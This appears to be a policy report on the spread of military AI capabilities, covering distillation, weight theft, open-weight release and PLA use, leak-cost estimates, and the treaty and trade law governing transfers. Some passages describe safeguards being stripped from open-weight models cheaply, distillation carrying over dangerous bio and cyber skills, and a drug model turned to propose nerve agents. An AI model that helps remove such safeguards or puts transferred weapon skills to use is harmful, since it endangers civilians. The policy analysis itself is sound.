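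The companies and their government reject the charge. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model came from its own innovations, and *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies use too. Anthropic competes with these firms and campaigns for export controls, but others have made similar accusations, and the collecting almost certainly happened. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI has made the same complaint about Moonshot. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and described the practice as the core of those companies' development strategy.

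It is much less certain how much the companies gained from distillation. The agencies say that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but not how many months it saves. They also say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied data. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that fewer exchanges than these companies collected can produce a large improvement. It also found that a distilled model can become better at dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied answers contain little about either. If that holds up, a supplier can't protect a dangerous skill just by refusing questions about it, because general reasoning ability carries over. MyJoyOnline quotes a more modest view from Trevor Koverko, who runs an AI data company, that distillation transfers selected capabilities and the copy stays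 weaker than the original.

Armed forces distil models too. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one of them, researchers from an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was already years old when that paper appeared. The total of 80 may overstate how often Chinese military researchers distil US models, because at least some of the papers seem to be about engineers distilling their own models to make them small enough for a drone.

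### Theft and the movement of experts

A rival that stole a model's weights would have the whole model at once. Kimi K3 consists of 2.8 trillion numbers. At one byte each, they would take about six hours to copy over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection, and the owner could never get them back. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). But no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights, so any estimate of this risk rests on judgement. The closest public cases involve designs. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with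 Chinese firms.

Experts also carry know-how when they change jobs legally, and their former employers cannot take it back. They still need chips, colleagues and months or years of work to rebuild what they know how to make. Restricting these experts harms a country that depends on foreign talent. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. Suspicion can even cause the loss it is meant to prevent. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California. It let him leave in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

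### Open release and its military users

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get the whole model within hours. In practice, the safeguards are lost too, because users can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's China committee, put the cost of removing them from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Users also adapt and rename open-weight models and build them into other products, so nobody can trace all the copies.

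Open-weight models suit armed forces because they run on isolated networks. A hosted model exposes every question to its supplier, and sometimes to the supplier's competitors. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been silently forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, including surveillance footage from a user who was probably connected to the PLA. DeepSeek also silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude, which exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

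In 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, an intelligence-processing tool they had built on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them once the model was public, as Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* points out.

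The PLA's purchasing notices now name Chinese models. International Business Times UK reported that DeepSeek appeared in a dozen notices in 2025, though Reuters could not authenticate every notice in the collection used for that count. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes newer notices from the House investigation. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that would support work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A request in May named four model families that had to work offline, and a notice in July specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack". These notices show what the PLA wanted to buy, but the investigating committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

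American forces are also interested in open models. In May 2026 the Defense Department signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The seven included the chip designer Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. To Vima's *Top AI Companies Agree to Pentagon Deals for Classified Work* interprets their inclusion as a sign that the Pentagon wants open models, which it can customise more freely.

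### The counterfactual test

Sharing a capability adds to proliferation only to the extent that someone gets it sooner than they otherwise would have. If a rival would have built an equally good model in nine months, a leak today shortens the lead over that rival by nine months. The leak has no effect on the lead if the rival already has such a model.

Since most sharing creates only a chance of a leak, a government can estimate the expected cost like this:

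expected months lost = chance of a leak × (months until the rival would have it anyway − months until the leak)

Suppose that a rival is nine months behind, and that giving one more allied agency hosted access creates a 2% chance that the capability leaks after three months. A leak then would erase the remaining six months of the lead, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 6, or 0.12 months, which is less than four days. Publishing the weights makes the leak certain and immediate, so the full nine months are lost. The 2% is invented, and in practice this probability is the hardest number to find. But the two results are so far apart that even a bad guess would rarely change which option loses more of the lead.

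Applying the test to ChatBIT makes Meta's release of Llama look less damaging than the headlines suggested. Alibaba had published a Qwen model of similar size in September 2023, months before the ChatBIT paper, so the PLA's researchers would probably have lost little by doing without Llama. The PLA's use of DeepSeek is an even clearer case, because a Chinese army could presumably get a Chinese company's model whether or not the company published it. Publication therefore mattered mainly to users without such access. The House committees reported that people from a PLA cyber unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, and had "moderate confidence" that these visits indicated a channel between the two.

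A supplier can misuse the test by applying it to one request at a time. Suppose 200 organisations have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the capability. Each request looks harmless, but the chance of at least one leak is 18%. A government should therefore estimate the risk of the whole access programme before it approves the first user.

The argument that a rival would soon have the capability anyway can also become circular. If an American and a Chinese developer each publish a model because the other is about to, each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference. When a rival would get the capability depends partly on what other suppliers decide, and a government may be able to change those decisions by agreement. A government also can't treat all months of delay as equal, because a month is worth more if defenders use it to repair their systems.

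### Rival states and armed groups

A rival state such as China has its own developers, chips and spies, so it would get most AI capabilities fairly soon without help. A leak can speed this up by months at most, but those months may still matter a great deal because a large army or intelligence service has the staff to use what it gets. A supplier worried about China should focus on what China would take longest to produce itself, which is currently advanced chips more than any particular model.

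An armed group can't train a frontier model. It gets the capability only when somebody publishes a model or fails to police a hosted one, so it may go without indefinitely. A single open release can therefore make a much bigger difference to the group than to the state. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, and not just by how far behind they are. Judging by what a model can do is clearly right for armed groups, because a model nine months behind the best one can still be good enough to attack a hospital's network if the hospital's defences are even older.

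A possible example began in late September 2026, when an attacker started breaching several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool from China, running on a DeepSeek model. Nobody can say how much the model added without knowing what the attacker could have done alone.

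A group can do only so much with published weights. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs a cluster of data-centre chips, so most groups would have to rent one, and the provider can notice what they are doing. Weapons also need more than software. The Yemeni cell already had the hardware and some expertise, and its test still seems to have failed. But the cell lacked programmers, and it used Claude in their place. A Chinese user in the same set of cases produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. That user probably saved only time, since China's defence industry has plenty of engineers.

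### The precedent of encryption

People who believe controls on copyable software never work often cite the 1990s, when American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the reader needs to unscramble it. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. American companies could generally sell mass-market software abroad only with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one of these keys in eight days, using about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key, which Americans were free to use at home, would have taken him about 10²⁶ times as long.

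Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon turned up in other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters published PGP's source code on paper, and volunteers overseas scanned a later edition back into a working program. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

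The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption, however, because many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product and so sold weak encryption or none. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the controls had caused a delay, and it recommended relaxing but not abolishing them. Intelligence agencies could presumably read more foreign messages for several more years. But the delay mostly affected ordinary people and businesses, because anyone with a strong reason to hide their messages could install PGP. The controls were still putting website visitors at risk in 2015, when researchers found that many sites accepted the weak export keys.

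The spread of encryption in the 1990s is a good precedent for open-weight models, because it showed that a government can't recall software once the public has it. It is a poor precedent for closed models. The mathematics behind the encryption program PGP was in public journals, and a competent programmer could rebuild the software on a home computer. Rebuilding a frontier model from a published paper takes an enormous amount of computing power, and a hosted model never leaves its owner's machines.

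Graylin and Rosenwasser make the modern version of the argument. They note that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls, and that Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Neither fact proves much about whether controls work. The gap might have narrowed faster without them, and Z.ai can't have built a model in a day, so the restriction may have affected the release date and advertising but not the model's capability. Their argument is stronger on trade. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In 2026 they accounted for about 61% of use among its top models. A government that cuts off foreign customers may lose them to a supplier with fewer restrictions, and then it can no longer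 watch or limit what they do.

Delaying a capability's spread can be worthwhile even if the control eventually fails. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Holding Mythos back gave defenders roughly five months to find and repair flaws before anyone could download a comparable tool. Delaying encryption had no such benefit for the public, because encryption is a defence and the delay left the people waiting for it at risk.

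## Checking which international obligations apply

International law may forbid a transfer even when a government has decided that the capability is worth sharing and unlikely to leak. Whether it does depends on which treaties the state has joined, and the major military powers have joined different ones. China, for example, is a party to *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), which requires exporters to assess how a buyer might use conventional weapons. The United States signed it but told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party, and Russia never signed.

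| Treaty | United States | China | Russia | Britain | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | Party | Party | Party | Party | Party |
| Additional Protocol I to those Conventions (1977) | Signed only | Party | Party | Party | Not signed |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Party | Party | Party | Party | Not signed |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Party | Party | Party | Party | Not signed |
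| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Party | Party | Party | Party | Signed only |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements (1994) | Member | Member | Member | Member | Member |
| Anti-personnel mine ban (1997) | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Party | Not signed |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Signed only | Party | Not signed | Party | Signed only |

Every state, whichever treaties it has joined, is bound by customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. It is also bound by orders that the UN Security Council issues under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, such as arms embargoes. None of the treaties in the table mentions AI, so lawyers have to decide whether terms written for missiles and germs cover a trained model.

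### Building a capability

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a state studies or develops the weapon and also applies when it buys one, so an army that imports a drone can't rely on the manufacturer's legal review. Reviewers check whether any treaty specifically bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets without hitting civilians indiscriminately.

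Each party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions chooses its own procedure for reviewing new weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) guide to weapons reviews quotes an earlier commentary's interpretation that Article 36 of the protocol requires at least some internal procedure. Outsiders can rarely check the reviews because no state has to publish them. According to the ICRC's *Review of new weapons*, few countries are known to have set up a formal system.

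The United States is not a party to Protocol I, but the Pentagon has reviewed the legality of its weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) argues that the protocol's Article 36 only wrote down an existing customary duty to carry out one's obligations in good faith. On that view, the United States must also find out whether a weapon is lawful before using it. But American policy determines the form and depth of its reviews, and a defence secretary can change that policy without notifying anyone.

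AI makes it harder to decide what needs a weapons review. A drone that selects its own targets is clearly a weapon, but software like Maven, which suggests targets to an officer, could be classed as an intelligence tool and, like a map, go unreviewed. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that target-recognition software is a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile or in a data centre, because its legal status depends on its effects. That argument is persuasive where officers have only seconds to consider each suggestion, and less persuasive where the software is one source among many.

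It is also harder to say when a review is finished. A rifle that passes will behave the same way next year, but a model may behave differently after its developer retrains it, or when the army uses it in a city instead of a desert. For a review to be useful, reviewers therefore have to record which version the army tested and under what conditions, and repeat the review after major changes.

The biological and chemical weapons conventions prohibit parties from ever developing these weapons, so governments cannot approve them case by case. The conventions cover biological agents, toxins and toxic chemicals whatever their origin or method of production, including those designed by an AI model. Whether a substance is permitted depends on its purpose. A laboratory may hold a deadly agent for vaccine research, for example, but only in types and quantities that fit that use.

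An experiment published in 2022 shows how the purpose test applies to AI. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, changed a drug-discovery model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them and wanted to warn others of the danger, so they were not developing a weapon. A state that ran the same search to choose a new nerve agent would arguably have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention before it made any chemicals. Inspectors would struggle to detect such a search because they check chemicals and factories, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

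### Supplying it to others

The treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons also forbid helping others to get them, but their wording differs. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids helping "anyone", in any way, to do what it prohibits. The Biological Weapons Convention bans transfers of weapons to any recipient, but its clause on assistance mentions only states and international organisations. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers may not help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but they may help one another, as the United States helps Britain.

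Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to refuse support to armed groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to maintain export controls on related materials and technology. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, writes that existing controls cover AI models, algorithms and training data intended for such weapons, even when they are not on a control list.

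It is less clear what these duties mean for a developer that publishes a model with strong biological skills. The phrase "in any way to assist" is broad, but nobody reads it as banning biology textbooks. A government would have more trouble defending a release if its own testers had reported that the model gave substantial help with weapons.

Parties to the same three treaties also undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Developing countries have long cited these clauses when objecting to export controls. A supplier that refuses a biology model to another party should therefore be able to point to a weapons risk. But the clauses do not entitle any state to a particular model, so in practice they mainly give the refused state grounds for complaint.

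The Arms Trade Treaty sets two tests for transfers of conventional weapons. Article 6 forbids a transfer if it would break a UN embargo or another of the supplier's treaties, or if the supplier knows that the recipient would use the items for genocide, crimes against humanity or specified war crimes. If Article 6 does not forbid the transfer, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the items could undermine peace and security or help someone commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. The exporter must also consider ways to reduce these risks, and must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

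It is disputed whether any of this applies to software. The treaty lists eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms, and adds their ammunition and parts. *ATT Scope* (2026), a statement by Control Arms, a coalition of campaign groups, notes that the list largely follows a UN register from 1991 and that some considered it out of date when states adopted it. Supporters of a wide reading point to Article 4, on parts and components, since a missile needs its guidance program as much as its motor. Control Arms' *Parts and Components* (2026) observes that components can also keep a weapon working long after delivery, which is also true of software updates.

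However, Article 4 covers parts only when the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a listed weapon, and that phrase fits hardware much better than code. A 2011 draft covered technology for developing and maintaining weapons, but the final text does not, which also favours a narrow reading. Software installed in an exported drone is probably covered as part of the drone, while software sent separately to a headquarters probably is not.

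The parties could settle the matter, since their conference can review the treaty's scope in light of new technology (SIPRI 2021). They can also amend the text by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach consensus, but an amendment applies only to states that accept it. Meanwhile, many governments avoid the problem by putting military software on their national control lists. EU members must apply their common export criteria to everything on the EU's military list, including software.

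Suppliers outside the Arms Trade Treaty still have to consider common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, in which parties promise to "respect and to ensure respect for" the Conventions. At a minimum, a state may not encourage violations. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 1986 that the United States had encouraged violations by producing a manual for Nicaraguan rebels. In its 2016 commentary, the Red Cross interprets the article as also forbidding arms transfers when the supplier expects, from the facts or from past conduct, that the recipient will use the arms to violate the Conventions. It also interprets the article as requiring states to do what they reasonably can to prevent violations by others. The United States denies that it has a legal duty to prevent others' violations, though it says it promotes compliance as a matter of policy.

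In April 2024 the ICJ declined to order Germany to stop supplying arms to Israel, but it reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to a party to a conflict. This suggests that the judges see common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions as relevant to export decisions.

A supplier may also share responsibility for what the recipient does. Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, applies when a state helps another to commit a wrongful act. The helper must know the circumstances, and the act must be one that would be unlawful for the helper too. The ICJ treats this rule as customary law, so it applies to the United States as well as Germany. According to the Commission's commentary, the help need not be essential if it contributes significantly to the act, but the supplier must have meant to facilitate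 the act. Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge alone should be enough. If intent is necessary, few suppliers will ever be liable, because most mean only to help their partner win the war.

### Trade law and the security exception

Export controls on chips also have to comply with trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on goods, forbids members from restricting exports through quotas or licences and requires them to treat all members alike. A licence requirement for China but not for Japan appears to break both rules.

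Governments defend such controls with the security exception in GATT Article XXI. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, provided the action falls into one of a few categories, including trade in arms, trade in other goods to supply a military, and measures in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each member judges for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019, a WTO panel disagreed in a dispute Ukraine had brought against Russia, holding that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the claimed interest is plausible. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine were plainly an emergency and its measures were not obviously unrelated to that emergency.

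China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022. The US trade office (USTR) page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists claims under the GATT and the WTO agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property. Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade* that China accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far. Taiwan asked to join the talks, citing its chip industry's 26% share of world semiconductor revenue. In its reply, USTR restated the American position that the WTO can't review national security questions.

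The United States could reasonably argue that advanced chips supply China's armed forces at least indirectly. An "emergency" would be harder to show, since panels have looked for something close to armed conflict or an acute crisis, and rivalry over technology may not qualify. But a panel may never rule on this. China has requested only consultations, the opening step of a WTO case, and USTR lists the dispute as pending with no entry after February 2023. Even a Chinese victory would probably change little, because a losing government can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments.

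Hosted access and rented computing power are services, so they fall under a different WTO agreement, which has its own security exception with almost the same wording. A government that extends its controls from chip exports to remote use therefore needs a second legal defence, but it can use much the same arguments.

### Wassenaar and the two European AI texts

Many national control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a political commitment that is not legally binding. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China or Israel. They agree on one list of weapons and one of dual-use items, and tell each other about certain sales and refusals. Each member makes its own licensing decisions. The lists become law only when a government adopts them at home, as the EU does in its regulation on dual-use exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime,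 which covers larger drones, is also not legally binding.

Wassenaar members can change the control lists only by consensus, which gives Russia a veto. In 2024 the United States and several partners bypassed this requirement by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. Wassenaar is a political commitment, so members don't need permission to adopt controls beyond those the group has agreed.

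The lists cover some AI. As SIPRI explains, they control software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and technology "required" for the item's controlled performance. A general learning algorithm rarely meets either test, but a model trained on labelled images of tanks for a particular missile probably does. Material in the public domain is generally exempt, so a developer that publishes a model's weights may remove them from the controls. Brockmann points out that states have never agreed which military uses of AI carry an overriding risk, so each licensing office has to decide for itself.

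The EU AI Act is binding law in the EU, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as a better framework for military AI. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so if an army lends a surveillance system to the police, the Act applies to the police. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public must comply with the Act even if an army is one of its customers.

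The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy leaves out national defence because the organisation's 1949 statute places defence outside its remit. Parties may also exempt activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Neither text would therefore stop a European government from sending targeting software to an ally.

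### A request for target-recognition software

Suppose a European state belongs to the Arms Trade Treaty and Protocol I, and a partner fighting off an invasion asks it for software that finds military vehicles in drone video. The partner would install one copy on attack drones and use another at headquarters, where analysts would choose artillery targets.

The supplier's lawyers first check for embargoes, since a UN arms embargo on the partner would bar the transfer. They then decide whether the Arms Trade Treaty covers the software. It probably does if the supplier ships drones with the program installed. The treaty probably doesn't cover the copy for headquarters, but applying weaker tests to that copy would be odd because it could direct far more firepower. The EU's export criteria apply to both copies if the software is on the military list, so the lawyers assess the two together.

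Officials next consider what the supplier knows about the partner's conduct. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024) collects the views of treaty members. Most take "knowledge" to mean reliable information available to the state when it approves the transfer, and some include information it should have had. The guide also gives the ICRC's test, under which a state must refuse if it has "substantial grounds to believe" that the recipient would use the weapons for the listed crimes. Officials therefore can't avoid the prohibition by not reading UN reports on the partner's air strikes.

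Suppose officials find some unlawful strikes by the partner but no policy of attacking civilians. The transfer passes Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, and they move on to the risk assessment in Article 7, for which they need to know how the software performs where the partner will use it. Say it detects 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. In a trial with 500 of each, it flags 475 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about 2% of its alerts are wrong. On a road with 20 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, the same error rates mean it flags 19 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so more than half of its alerts are wrong.

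A mistaken strike is not automatically a serious violation, but Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A commander who knows the error rate and orders strikes on unchecked alerts would break that rule. The risk therefore depends heavily on how the partner plans to use the software. The supplier could require a person to check each alert against a second source, provide the software only after training, or limit it to detecting tanks and artillery, which civilians do not use. If checkers caught nine in ten of the false alerts on that road, 2 wrong targets would remain alongside the 19 correct ones, though tired or hurried checkers would catch fewer.

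Whether the remaining danger is "overriding" depends partly on which country assesses it. According to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, some states take the word to mean a "clear" or "substantial" risk, and others take it to mean that harm is "more likely than not". If officials estimate a 30% chance that the software will contribute to serious violations, a state using the "more likely than not" test could approve the export, while a state using the "substantial" risk test would probably refuse. The partner's right to defend itself matters when officials assess the effect on peace and security, but it does not excuse unlawful strikes.

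In this case the supplier could reasonably approve the drone version for use against armoured vehicles and postpone the headquarters version until the partner shows how its analysts check targets. If the partner is a party to Protocol I, it must also review the software under Article 36. Because the supplier is helping one side in a war, its lawyers must address the law of neutrality, which traditionally forbids a neutral government to supply arms to either side, though many states now argue that they may help the victim of an illegal invasion.

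The supplier's obligations continue after delivery because the software needs updates. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a state that learns of new problems is only "encouraged" to reassess its approval. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions and the rule on assisting wrongful acts are stricter, since each update could count as new assistance, given with more knowledge than before. A supplier that hosts the model can end access immediately, but its usage records make it difficult to deny knowing about unlawful strikes.

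Domestic courts may also review the decision. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel. In October 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the decision belonged to the minister, and gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence.

### When a treaty blocks a capability

A government that wants a forbidden capability can reinterpret the treaty, rely on an exception or withdraw. Governments have tried all three with the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans its parties from using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines. The convention defines these as mines designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person".

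The definition of a mine excludes a charge that a soldier fires by remote control, so a party to the treaty could use AI to recognise approaching troops and alert an operator. If the software set off the charge itself, a government might call the device an autonomous weapon instead of a mine, but other parties would have good reason to object because the victim's presence would still cause the explosion.

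Ukraine tried to rely on an exception. It joined the ban on anti-personnel mines in 2005 but has used them since Russia's full-scale invasion. The United States, which never joined, announced in late 2024 that it would supply more, although Ukraine had promised not to acquire any. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the convention. It could not simply withdraw, because a withdrawal takes effect only after six months or, if the state is then in an armed conflict, only once that conflict ends.

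ICDS (2026), a defence institute in Tallinn, interprets Ukraine's case for suspending the Mine Ban Treaty as an appeal to a general rule that allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that nobody could have foreseen such a war when it joined. The institute doubts this argument because the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war. The other parties rejected the suspension in December 2025, and stated in their final report that the treaty does not allow it (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

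Five of Russia's neighbours chose to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention before they faced the same problem. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia recommended leaving to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", as JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025) reported. Finland followed in April. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The clause meant to keep states in the treaty during a war gave them a reason to leave in peacetime, because all five could have remained bound until the end of any war that broke out during the notice period.

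The military case for withdrawing is plausible but weaker than it first appears. ICDS cites Russia's defensive line of more than 800 kilometres, whose dense minefields helped stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive. But those fields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the convention allows, and the institute's tactical discussion doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show how much anti-personnel mines would add. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals put civilians at needless risk. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites a count of at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025. That figure shows how much harm such weapons do, although the withdrawals had barely begun to take effect and did not cause these casualties.

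Finland left the mine ban treaty quickly, but rebuilding the capability will take years. It destroyed more than a million mines to comply with the treaty and now plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that production should begin by 2028 and that the army expects full delivery in the 2030s. For much of its first decade outside the treaty, Finland will have suffered the political damage of leaving but will not yet have the mines it left to acquire.

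Withdrawal also complicates cooperation with allies that remain in the convention, which forbids its parties to help anyone use these mines. Canada, which leads NATO's multinational force in Latvia, is still bound, so its soldiers can't help Latvian troops lay the mines. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), predicts particular difficulty between Finland and Sweden, because the two cooperate closely and Sweden interprets the ban strictly. The allies will need to agree in advance who may plan minefields, transport mines or lay them in a joint defence.

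The damage to the treaty itself is harder to measure. Its membership fell from 166 to 161, and the remaining parties expressed "regret" in their final report. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought that wording too weak. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. The United States is not a party to the treaty, so its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, could change its policy by memo. In the month the parties met, he ordered a new policy that lets American commanders use mines without geographic limits.

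The five states still have obligations under an older protocol on mines, which requires measures such as marking or fencing minefields, and under customary law, which forbids indiscriminate attacks. Finland says it will keep its mines in storage during peacetime.

The treaties that matter for military AI have different exit rules. A state can leave the Arms Trade Treaty on 90 days' notice, even during a war, but remains responsible for obligations that arose while it was a member. Protocol I requires a year's notice, and a state at war when the year ends stays bound until the conflict is over. Governments negotiating limits on autonomous weapons will have to choose between these models. Preventing states from leaving during a war protects a rule when it matters most, but the landmine withdrawals suggest that it can also lead states that expect to be attacked to leave before a war begins.

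## Choosing between withholding, conditional sharing and open release

A government's treaties determine which options it may consider. Once its lawyers have ruled out the unlawful ones, officials can compare the rest by how much each would benefit the supplier, how much it would add to the capability's spread, and how easily the supplier could reverse it.

### Why the law comes first

A legal duty rules out some options regardless of their benefits. If officials could weigh a breach against its military benefit, a large enough benefit would justify any transfer, even help with a nerve agent, and the treaty's other parties would have gained nothing from the promise. Some treaties call for judgement, but only on specified questions. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, for example, an exporting state must judge whether a risk is overriding.

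Lawyers seldom have to rule out a whole form of sharing, because adding a condition can make it lawful. For example, a transfer of targeting software can become lawful if a person must check each alert. Officials then consider the version with checks as a separate option. Political commitments are not law, so they belong in the later comparison of options.

Realists in international relations think this gives law too much authority. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent influence. No world government enforces treaties, so a state that keeps its promise while its rival cheats may lose a war as a result. On this view, officials should breach a treaty if the benefit outweighs the expected retaliation and damage to reputation. Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban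 fits the theory well, since the other parties could object but could not stop it.

Most arms treaties already address this problem with a withdrawal clause. A government that thinks a treaty endangers it can leave openly, wait out the notice period and then choose freely, as Finland did. It can't fairly benefit from other states' promises while quietly discounting its own. Officials who weigh the harm of each breach against its benefits will also tend to underestimate the harm, because their own ministry benefits this year and the damage to the treaty affects everybody later. Even if realists are right about how states behave, officials are still bound by domestic law, which often incorporates the treaty.

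The reply is weakest for a state like Ukraine, which could not leave the treaty during the war. A government in that position may decide that survival justifies a breach. It should then say it is breaking the law and accept responsibility, since a low number in a spreadsheet would hide the decision from courts, legislators and allies.

### Comparing the lawful options

Suppose an ally asks for a military AI model and every option is lawful. A rival will match the capability on its own in 12 months. A leak would come at month 6 on average, giving the rival the capability six months early. Officials judge that each of those months would do the supplier 10 units of harm, on the same scale they use for benefits. All these numbers are invented.

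result = 12 × monthly benefit − chance of a leak × 6 × monthly cost of rival possession

| Option | Monthly benefit | Benefit over 12 months | Chance of a leak | Expected cost of a leak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 5% | 3 | −3 |
| Hosted access | 3 | 36 | 15% | 9 | 27 |
| Hand over weights | 4 | 48 | 40% | 24 | 24 |

The benefit includes only what the supplier gains from sharing, such as a stronger ally or better intelligence in return. The supplier can use the model in all three cases, so its own use does not affect the comparison. Withholding still carries a 5% risk because a spy can steal the model directly from the supplier.

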